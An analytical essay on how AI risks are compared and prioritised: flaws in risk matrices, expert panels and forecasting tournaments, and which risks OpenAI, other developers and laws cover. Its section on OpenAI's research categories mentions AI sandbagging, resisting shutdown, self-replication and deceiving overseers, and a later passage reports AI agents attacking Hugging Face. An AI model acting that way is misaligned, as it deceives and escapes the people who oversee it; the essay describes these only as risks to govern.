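The errors are worst when more severe events are rarer. Suppose every risk on a manager's list has a probability of 0.75 minus its severity. A risk with severity 0.6 has probability 0.15 and an expected loss of 0.09, and it goes in a yellow cell. A risk with severity 0.4 has probability 0.35 and an expected loss of 0.14, but it goes in the green cell because its severity and probability are both low. Every yellow risk has a smaller expected loss than every green one, so a manager choosing between a yellow and a green risk would pick the larger one more often by tossing a coin. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, point out that such lists are common because organisations have already worked to make the most serious events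 rare.

Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, sometimes less than 10%. Many pairs get the same rating even though one risk is much larger. In a US Army matrix that Wall reproduces, the scores run only from 1.0 to 4.4, while real risks can differ by a factor of millions.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested the problem on twelve infections that blood transfusions might pass on, using Canadian data. The more severe infections were generally rarer, as Cox's argument requires. The low-risk cells contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, but the matrix did not rank any real infection above a riskier one. Reversals appeared only when the researchers added four hypothetical infections based on a curve fitted to the data. Two of these landed in the medium category with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while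 a real virus with a risk of 3 stayed in the low category. The researchers concluded that matrices can inform decisions but should not drive them.

Julian Talbot (2018) defends matrices as a way to get people talking, which he thinks is sometimes more useful than the rating. He also says they focus managers on the most important risks. In a reply to the critics, he accepts most of their findings but argues that studying a poorly defined matrix apart from the information people put into it is a poor guide to results in practice. His defence is reasonable for a matrix that helps a team decide what to discuss first, but much weaker for one used to divide a budget, where the order and size of the risks matter. Another common defence is that there are too few data for anything better. Wall replies that the experts who place risks in cells could help build a numerical model instead.

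The matrix that Wisakanto and colleagues use for AI avoids some of these problems. Each likelihood level covers a factor of ten, from "1 in 10 or more" down to one in 100 million, with a further level for the practically impossible. The severity levels widen as they rise because harm from AI can cascade through society. Their lower limits grow by factors of about 21, 34, 55, 89 and 144, which are consecutive Fibonacci numbers (each is the sum of the two before it).

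Multiplying at each step lets the matrix cover everything from a car crash to a world war, but it can still rank risks in the wrong order. A 1 in 2 chance of 600 deaths gets a risk level of 5 out of 9. A 1 in 50 million chance of a billion deaths gets a 6, even though its expected loss is 20 deaths and the first risk's is 300. An assessor who worries about unlikely, extreme outcomes might want that ranking, but should choose it deliberately rather than let it follow from where the bands begin.

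### How category boundaries change rankings

Suppose misuse of AI has an expected loss of 6 units a year and accidents have an expected loss of 5, so misuse ranks first. If an analyst splits misuse into biological misuse (4 units) and cyber misuse (2 units), accidents rank first, even though the underlying risks have not changed.

A single limit on total risk can also allow more risk from one hazard than separate limits would. American regulators once limited the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million each for flying debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the old limits' sum. A launch with a risk of 60 in a million from debris and none from toxic gas or blast would pass under the new rule, though it would have failed under the old ones.

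Wisakanto and colleagues rate each category by its worst scenario. Splitting a category therefore can't hide its top rating, because the part that contains the worst scenario keeps it. The drawback is that a category with a hundred serious scenarios gets the same rating as a category with one.

Overlap between categories can cause the opposite error, making the total too high. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) lists eight illustrative AI risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control. An AI system that escapes its developers and shuts down a power grid belongs under both, so adding the two probabilities would count it twice.

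Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately let their categories overlap so that fewer hazards fall between them. This is sensible for finding scenarios, but an analyst has to remove the duplicates before adding anything up.

Another mistake is to rank a cause against an outcome. Competition between AI companies might lead them to skimp on safety testing, which could make both cyberattacks and loss of control more likely. Listing competition beside those two counts the same harm twice. It is better to estimate how much each risk would fall without competition. Suppose loss of control would fall from 5 units to 2, and cyberattacks from 4 to 3. Competition then accounts for 4 of the 9 units already counted. It may still be the best thing to work on, since reducing it would lower both risks.

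Even clear risk categories may predict future losses poorly. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why cyber risk classifications may be mispricing insurance cover* reports that one classification of cyber risks showed meaningful results on all four of the researchers' statistical tests, but its advantage was modest. One of the researchers said that classifications are more useful for explaining risks and planning for them than for forecasting.

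### How much risk is acceptable

Ranking two risks does not show whether either is low enough to accept. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Murray and colleagues translate this into one failure every 114,155 years for an aircraft that never stopped flying. A limit per hour doesn't cap the total number of failures, though. With 10,000 planes in the air at all times and a failure rate at the limit, there would be one such failure about every eleven years.

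Other industries set two limits on risk. In British nuclear power, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, a common rule requires operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

Regulators often agree on the acceptable risk to one person, which many set at 1 in a million a year, but they agree much less about large accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country.

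For AI, Wasil and colleagues suggest probability limits of 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation, and 1 in 1,000 for a dangerous concentration of power. They offer these only as illustrations and don't give a time period. If 1 in 1,000 is a yearly limit, risk at that level adds up to a 9.5% chance over a century. If it applies to each new model and companies release 20 a year, the chance is about 2% every year.

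These limits are also much looser than they look, because the harms are so large. Loss of control could mean human extinction. A 1 in 100,000 chance of killing eight billion people has an expected loss of 80,000 deaths, compared with 0.001 deaths for a 1 in a million chance of killing 1,000. A limit strict enough to make the expected losses equal would be almost impossible to verify, since the chance of a mistake in the safety argument would be far larger than the limit.

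AI lacks aviation's long accident records and has no natural unit like the flight-hour. Judging what benefits would justify the risk is also harder for AI. Maritime regulators took aviation's ratio of risk to benefit, with benefit measured by company revenue, and applied it to shipping. Koessler and colleagues think this would work badly for AI because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

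They recommend that companies use risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, and rely on those thresholds until risk estimates improve. A strict risk limit would also tempt a company to produce a low estimate. To make that harder, they suggest asking different assessors about different steps of a biological attack, from the idea to the release, so that no single assessor estimates the total.

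## How expert panels have ranked risks

When data are scarce, comparing different kinds of risk depends on expert judgement. In the 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied on such judgement to find out whether it was working on the right problems.

### The EPA's comparison of its own problems

For EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987), about 75 of the agency's managers and experts spent nine months comparing 31 environmental problems, from pesticides on food to abandoned waste sites. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*, describes how four groups each ranked the problems by one kind of harm: cancer, other illness, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" effects such as haze and damaged materials. They did not try to combine the four rankings, so they did not have to weigh one kind of harm against another, such as fish deaths against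 cancer cases.

No problem ranked high on all four lists. Indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, ranked high for both kinds of health risk and low for the other two kinds of harm, while global warming ranked low for health risks and high for the other two.

The experts' rankings did not match the EPA's priorities. The agency was putting little effort into radon, global warming and the thinning of the ozone layer, which its experts considered relatively large risks. It was putting a lot into hazardous waste sites and leaking underground tanks, which they ranked medium or low. Its priorities were closer to those of the public, who ranked chemical waste near the top and global warming near the bottom in opinion polls.

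This does not prove that the EPA had its priorities wrong. The experts ranked the risk that remained with existing controls in place, so factory discharges into rivers may have ranked low only because the agency had worked hard to control them. The experts also didn't assess the cost of reducing each risk. Morgenstern still suspected that moving money to the neglected problems would help, because the first steps against a problem tend to be the cheapest. He also noted that waste sites seemed to pose a low risk even without a long history of spending on them.

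The experts had to guess more than they had expected. For example, they had reasonably good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants, but hundreds of other chemicals might belong in the same category. The 30 could be a small part of the problem, or most of it if the EPA had studied the worst chemicals first. The experts ended up confident in their ranking, even though they could not measure most of the risks precisely.

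### Ranking from standard descriptions

A confident panel can still be wrong, and another panel might have ranked the same risks differently. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) complain in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* that nobody had checked whether such rankings were valid or reproducible. The categories also varied widely between exercises, and the materials made it hard to compare risks on everything that mattered.

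The Carnegie Mellon method gives everyone a summary sheet for each risk, with the same attributes in the same format. People then rank the risks in two ways. In the holistic procedure, they read the sheets and put the risks in order. In the multiattribute procedure, they decide how much weight each attribute deserves, and a formula uses those weights to calculate the order. If the two orders are very different, at least one of them is flawed.

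*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) tested the method on 218 risk managers, who ranked the dangers facing students at a fictional middle school. The two ranking procedures gave reasonably similar results. Different people and groups also produced similar rankings, even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most.

People who weigh harms differently can still agree on a ranking, because one risk is often worse than another under a wide range of weights. The weights matter more when one risk injures many students and kills none, while another almost never happens but could kill twenty. Morgan and colleagues found less agreement on risks they called high-variance, probably because they were bad in some respects and mild in others. AI risks often differ in this way, so they may be harder to rank than most dangers at a school.

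The method also works with people who are not risk managers. *Ecological Risk Ranking* (Willis, DeKay and colleagues, 2004) extended it to environmental damage, using 20 attributes, and had 23 members of the public rank ten hazards in an invented county. But the rankings in both studies had no effect on anyone's budget, whereas a ranking at the EPA would have.

### A survey of 272 experts on AI

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 AI risks using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had 272 experts from 37 countries and ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 completed every round.

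The 24 risks came from a catalogue at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely each level was over the next five years. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
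| Minor | None | $10,000 to $1 million | Interference in elections |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations take no new measures specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

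Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. These five had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
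| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are skills such as deception, weapons design and self-copying. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems. With mitigations, no risk fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

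The estimate for competitive dynamics fell by more than half, which might mean experts think modest measures could slow a race. But Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations only briefly, so the experts may have imagined different policies. They also point out that a high estimate has more room to fall.

### What a 21.5% chance of catastrophe means

Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as expert belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Nobody has checked whether catastrophes happen about a fifth of the time when experts like these give them a 20% chance. The researchers also use 10% only as a reference level, and small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it and change the count of 18.

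The intervals in the table show how much the panel's average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how much the experts disagreed. They disagreed widely about catastrophes. If nine experts say 2% and one says 90%, the average is 10.8%, though none of them gave that estimate.

The two highest estimates overlap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competitive dynamics is a cause of other risks on the list.

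Another difficulty is how to define a catastrophe. A million deaths and a loss of $100 billion both reach the top level, which implies $100,000 per death. Wisakanto and colleagues use $10 million per death at the lower levels of their scale, which would make a million deaths as bad as a loss of $10 trillion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their anchors may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

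MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, originally set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. Even the higher threshold may not require a single disaster. The group asked experts how likely each level of harm was "to occur" from a risk over five years, without specifying that the harm had to come from one event. One expert wrote that measures against AI discrimination would struggle to keep its cost below $20 billion a year. That comes to $100 billion over five years, so this expert was probably adding up annual losses, while others may have imagined one huge event.

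Another expert asked whether "harm" meant all the harm or only the increase over a world without AI, and gave the example of a formula that estimates kidney function. The formula overestimates how well some patients' kidneys work, so they miss out on transplants and may die. But the alternative may be a blood test that their insurance would not cover. Whether the formula causes those deaths depends on the baseline, which the question did not specify.

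The experts also had instructions to choose the most severe level if a risk could cause several kinds of harm. Suppose a risk has a 2% chance of reaching the top level in each of the ten kinds of harm. If these are independent, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%.

Someone who reads "21.5% chance of catastrophe" and pictures a million deaths may therefore be thinking of only a small part of what the experts meant. The study cannot show how large that part is, because the experts gave one set of probabilities for each risk, rather than separate ones for each kind of harm.

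Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 estimates as if the risks were independent, because they did not ask about the combined probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. Eighteen independent risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe.

### Who was on the panel

Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they included university researchers, risk managers from large companies and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes. Of those who gave these details, 45% worked at universities, 4% worked at leading AI companies, and 79% came from Europe or North America.

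People who choose to work on AI risk, and agree to take a long survey about it, are probably more worried than other AI experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn about it. Either way, requiring experience with AI risk tends to raise a panel's estimates.

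The experts estimated severity only for risks they claimed to know about, so a different group rated each one. In environmental harm, 34 people listed expertise, compared with 120 in dangerous capabilities. Overestimating every risk by the same factor would not change the ranking, but if the environmental specialists were more pessimistic about their subject than the others were about theirs, environmental harm would rank too high.

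A separate question avoided this problem because it was put to all 272 experts, who could each choose up to three of the 24 risks as their greatest concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27%, and power centralisation second, with 24%. Both were also among the five most severe risks, so their high positions don't depend only on who rated them. Overreliance on AI came eighth for concern but twentieth for severity.

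### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The panel compared AI risks only with each other. An earlier exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, compared AI with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. It ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes two groups of participants, superforecasters and specialists in the various risks. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that they typically spent dozens of hours on the task.

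The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimates for the period to 2100 were:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists in that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear war | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, while the specialists' estimates were higher for AI. But the specialists' estimates have the same weakness as the Delphi ranking, because AI specialists estimated the risk from AI and nuclear specialists estimated the risk from nuclear war.

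The two groups agreed much more on how to rank extinction risks. The specialists' estimates were seven or eight times as high as the superforecasters', but both groups rated AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to wipe out humanity.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, even though participants had an incentive to share their best arguments. The specialists were generally more pessimistic, and the difference was largest for the long-run threat from AI.

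These numbers are much lower than the Delphi results, but they are for a much larger catastrophe. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, whereas the Delphi scale requires only a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. An expert could give 20% to the Delphi threshold and 0.2% to the larger one without contradiction.

### Whose forecasts have been more accurate

Nobody can score a forecast about extinction by 2100, but the tournament also included short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 that had answers by 2025. Overall, the specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate.

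Both groups underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. The specialists had given this an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters had given it 2.3%. Across this result and those of three tests of AI ability, the specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 25%, and the superforecasters 10%.

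The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt found a similar result in an experiment. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the superforecasters he studied underestimated AI's progress by the widest margins, and still did so in the second year, when machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved.

Forecasting AI progress well does not show that specialists are right about AI risk, because predicting what AI can do is different from predicting whether it will kill people. Specialists also expected more progress than the superforecasters did in climate technology, where there was much less than either group predicted. The specialists' median forecast for the cost of clean hydrogen in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own fields,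 so their forecasts look good when progress is fast.

The institute checked whether good short-term forecasters were more or less worried about long-term risk than bad ones, and found almost no correlation. This may change as more questions resolve in 2030, but so far the results give little reason to prefer either group's estimates of extinction risk.

The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a reason to combine forecasts. However, even the median did not clearly beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. That rule is of little use for an unprecedented catastrophe, which has no trend to extend.

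### When the order is more reliable than the numbers

A panel can rank risks correctly even when all its probabilities are wrong. Suppose it gives three risks probabilities of 21%, 18% and 6%, when the true figures are 7%, 6% and 2%. The order is correct, but each probability is three times the true figure. Anyone who used the panel's figures to decide which risks exceed a 10% limit would pick the first two, although none of the three exceeds it.

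The ranking is reliable only if the panel's errors are similar across risks. If the panel exaggerated the first risk threefold and got the others right, the first should be 7%, which makes the second the largest. Errors are more likely to be similar when the same people judge every risk from comparable descriptions and against the same baseline, as in the Carnegie Mellon method. They are less likely to be when one risk is familiar, such as fraud, and another has never happened.

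The gap between two risks also has to be large compared with the uncertainty. The average severities of the top five risks in the Delphi study differ by only 0.05 on a five-point scale, so it makes little sense to argue about which comes first. There is better evidence that weapons and power centralisation belong near the top, because two different questions gave that result.

Agreement between groups that usually disagree is also useful evidence. The tournament supports ranking AI above nuclear war as an extinction risk more strongly than it supports any particular probability of extinction. Both groups could still be wrong in the same direction.

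Even a correct ranking doesn't show how much larger one risk is than another. *Augmenting the deliberative method for ranking risks* reports that the US Department of Homeland Security considered the Carnegie Mellon method for comparing threats, but needed to know more than their order. Threats that cause 100, 95 and 2 deaths a year would be ranked the same way as threats that cause 100, 3 and 2, even though the second threat is almost as serious as the first in one case and almost negligible in the other.

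## How developers and lawmakers choose which risks to cover

The experts in the Delphi survey put false information and power centralisation among the five most severe AI risks. Neither is on the list of dangers that OpenAI tests its models for before release. OpenAI screens risks instead of ranking them, and a risk goes on the list only if it meets every one of a set of criteria.

In a ranking, a risk that is hard to measure can still come first if the harm would be large enough. In a screen, failing one criterion is enough to keep it off. This makes screening strict. Suppose a risk really does meet five criteria, but the company has a 10% chance of misjudging each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of wrongly leaving the risk off is

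1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of the company's rules for dealing with severe risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. It gives five criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires | Something it would exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm | A fear that AI will do something terrible that nobody can describe |
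| Measurable | OpenAI can build or borrow tests that closely track the potential for harm | A skill that only people with security clearance can test |
| Severe | The harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars | A ransom attack that closes one hospital for a week |
| Net new | Nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those skills using the tools of 2021 | A fraud that is as common and as cheap as it was before AI |
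| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to put it right | Bad medical advice that does damage slowly until the developer corrects the model |

An old kind of attack can still count as net new if AI lets a new kind of person carry it out. For example, a state laboratory could make a dangerous virus in 2021 but a beginner could not, so a model that lets a beginner make one would create a net new risk. Using a fixed date also helps developers notice small increases that they would miss if they compared each model only with the previous one.

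OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the competitor had done this, publicly acknowledge the change and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards would also have to remain stronger than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that under this rule OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one.

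The criteria leave a lot of room for judgement. OpenAI's list includes AI self-improvement, although speeding up AI research doesn't directly injure anyone. OpenAI is concerned that new dangers could appear faster than people can find and control them, which is a less direct route to thousands of deaths than a virus.

### Tracked and research categories

OpenAI tracks three categories of capability that meet all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It keeps a threat model for each and sets two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. A model reaches "Critical" if it opens a route to severe harm with no real precedent, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well. In biology, a model that helps a novice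 make a known pathogen is High, and one that helps an expert create a highly dangerous new pathogen is Critical.

Five other capabilities are research categories:

- **Long-range autonomy:** carrying out a long plan, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it.
- **Sandbagging:** performing differently in safety tests than in real use.
- **Autonomous replication and adaptation:** surviving, copying itself, gathering resources and resisting shutdown.
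- **Undermining safeguards:** for example, by deceiving overseers or planting flaws in safety software.
- **Nuclear and radiological weapons:** helping someone obtain or build them.

Some of these need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others would do little harm directly but could weaken the safeguards against the tracked risks. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for them but sets no High or Critical thresholds. They can still affect a release. For example, if a model is High in cybersecurity and can also undermine safeguards, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards would work anyway.

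The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did something very close to OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy, but tracking that capability would not necessarily have prevented the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring had not covered every training and testing run in which models used tools. Moving a capability from one list to the other would not have closed that gap in coverage.

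Choosing to cover a risk also doesn't settle where its threshold should be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, raises its strongest concern about the cybersecurity threshold. Cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions. If that threshold is too high, a model could be dangerously misaligned without triggering those safeguards.

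### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds in the framework, which mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by the end of November.

In the meantime, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) still applied version 2's threshold when it named GPT-6 Astra the first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. In version 2, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and had promised to halt development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Instead, it paused some of the training, described stronger safeguards in a series of posts, and judged them good enough for release. The safeguards may well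 have been adequate, but OpenAI was working out the standard while deciding whether Astra met it.

Later OpenAI posts suggest where the revision is heading. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, says the company is working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about the risk of continuing a training run. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release.

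OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits for the whole industry. The thresholds would depend largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI treats as an approximation of general intelligence. To go beyond the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor the model.

A limit based on perplexity would remove much of the need for screening, because it would apply to any very capable model, whatever harm the model might do. But perplexity doesn't show whether a model is unusually good at virology or at hacking, so developers would still need a list of risks to decide which safeguards to build.

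### Whether persuasion belongs on the list

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk, and OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" in that category in 2024. Version 2 dropped the category. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria, citing its definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the measures that would replace it: OpenAI's rules for how its models behave, restrictions on using them for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

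Critics correctly objected that models were becoming more persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

This result shows that researchers can measure persuasion, one of the criteria, although winning a donation doesn't show that the same persuasion could swing an election. It also makes the harm seem newer, which is another criterion. Propaganda is very old, but in 2021 nobody could give every voter in a country a private conversation with someone more persuasive than a professional canvasser.

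Hackenburg and colleagues' findings do not by themselves show that the harm from persuasion is severe in OpenAI's sense. A manipulated election may cause no deaths or economic damage, in which case it does not qualify, however many votes changed. Persuasion could lead to mass deaths, for example by inciting violence, but an analyst would need evidence for the steps from persuasion to violence to mass deaths. OpenAI could therefore accept all of these findings and still leave persuasion off its list of covered risks. The disagreement is about whether a definition of severe harm should include damage to democracy.

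OpenAI's better argument is that persuasion needs a different remedy. A company can train a model to refuse to help someone make a virus, and few people will miss the help. Harmful persuasion is harder to separate from ordinary work, since honest and dishonest campaign speeches may need the same skill. A pattern of use, such as hundreds of fake accounts posting the same message, often reveals an influence operation, but the company can see that pattern only after it releases the model.

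OpenAI can monitor for misuse only on models it runs itself. In August 2025 it released two models, called gpt-oss, that anyone can download and run on their own computers. For models like these, testing before release is the company's last chance to act. Tracking a risk also commits a company to making a decision before each release, whereas a ban in the terms of service takes effect only when someone enforces it.

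OpenAI has since covered manipulation again, in a second document that explains how it meets its legal duties in Europe and California. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation includes influence operations and election interference, which make up much of what version 2 had dropped.

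The practical change so far seems small. A law can require a company to consider a risk, but the company still needs a way to assess it. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks and defines three capability tiers for each. It has no such tiers for manipulation, calls its approach "exploratory", and repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

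### What other companies and governments cover

OpenAI credits Meta with part of the idea for its criteria. Meta's February 2025 framework used four criteria that are nearly the same: a risk had to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. It had no separate criterion for measurement, but a plausible risk had to include a scenario that testers could simulate, which has nearly the same effect.

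Similar criteria do not guarantee similar lists, and companies that see the same evidence have made different choices. Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. It was concerned about models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. These were the main lists in 2025:

| Source of the list | Main risks covered | Includes manipulation? |
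|---|---|---|
| Meta, February | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | No |
| OpenAI, April | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | No |
| Anthropic, May | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | No |
| European code of practice, July | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control | Yes |
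| Google DeepMind, September | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research; AI that undermines human control | Yes |
| California's SB 53, September | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by unsupervised AI; AI that evades control | No |

Anthropic was still studying cyberattacks at that point and had not set a threshold for them. It rewrote its policy in February 2026.

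Every company that signs the European code has to assess four named risks, the same four that OpenAI's governance framework covers, and look for others. The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk partly by its effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no minimum number of deaths, so a harm to democracy can qualify. A company has to do risk modelling for each risk it identifies, as well as report test scores.

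California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The threshold for "severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is much higher, so an attack that killed 200 people would meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's.

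SB 53 is also narrower because it covers only the kinds of incident it lists. Its cyberattack category includes only attacks in which the AI acts without meaningful human oversight. If a gang directed the attack and used AI as a tool, the damage might not count, even if it came to several billion dollars. The law mainly requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing these risks, and it does not set how much risk is acceptable.

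### What screening tends to leave out

When a company favours risks it can measure, it may give less priority to dangers it can't easily test, such as nuclear weapons. OpenAI moved these from its tracked list to its research list partly because the relevant knowledge is classified, so it can't fully study the danger without government help. It also reasoned that a bomb-maker would still need nuclear material and special equipment. But secrecy doesn't make a weapon less dangerous, and a risk that nobody tests may look small because there are no test results. The difference between tested and untested risks can grow over time, since researchers find it easier to improve an existing test than to invent one.

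Sudden harms are also more likely to be covered. If AI helped criminals steal $1 million from each of 2,000 companies, the total would be $2 billion, but California's definition would not count it unless the thefts were a single incident. OpenAI's fifth criterion can include a slow harm if nobody can undo it. But people usually find out whether a harm is reversible by trying to reverse it. If humans were gradually losing influence, a company that waited for proof that the loss was irreversible might get it too late to act.

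The lists also favour risks that fit what a developer does. A company can test its model for hacking skill but not for competition between companies, which tied for the highest average severity in the Delphi survey. Power centralisation is harder still to cover, since the developer might be the one who ends up with the power. Companies also have a financial reason to leave risks out, because every risk they admit may delay a product. This is a good reason to have someone outside the company check its criteria and how it applies them, though I don't think it shows that OpenAI dropped persuasion in bad faith.

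### The case for a short list

A longer list would create more work and more false alarms. Every tracked category needs a threat model, tests, thresholds and safeguards, and a company has to repeat much of this work for each major release. If the test for each risk has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model and the errors are independent, a company that tracks three risks will get at least one false alarm for 14% of harmless models. If it tracked all 24 risks in the Delphi survey, it would get one for 71%. Staff who saw an alarm for most models would probably start to assume that alarms were false, including one about a virus.

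A short list is also easier to enforce. When OpenAI writes that a model with a certain cyber capability needs certain safeguards, employees and outsiders can check whether the company applied them. A promise to consider every harm AI might do to society is almost impossible to break. Others may also be better able to handle some of the harms a company leaves out. For instance, an election authority can require campaigns to label AI-generated advertisements regardless of whose AI they used, while OpenAI's rules apply only to its own products.

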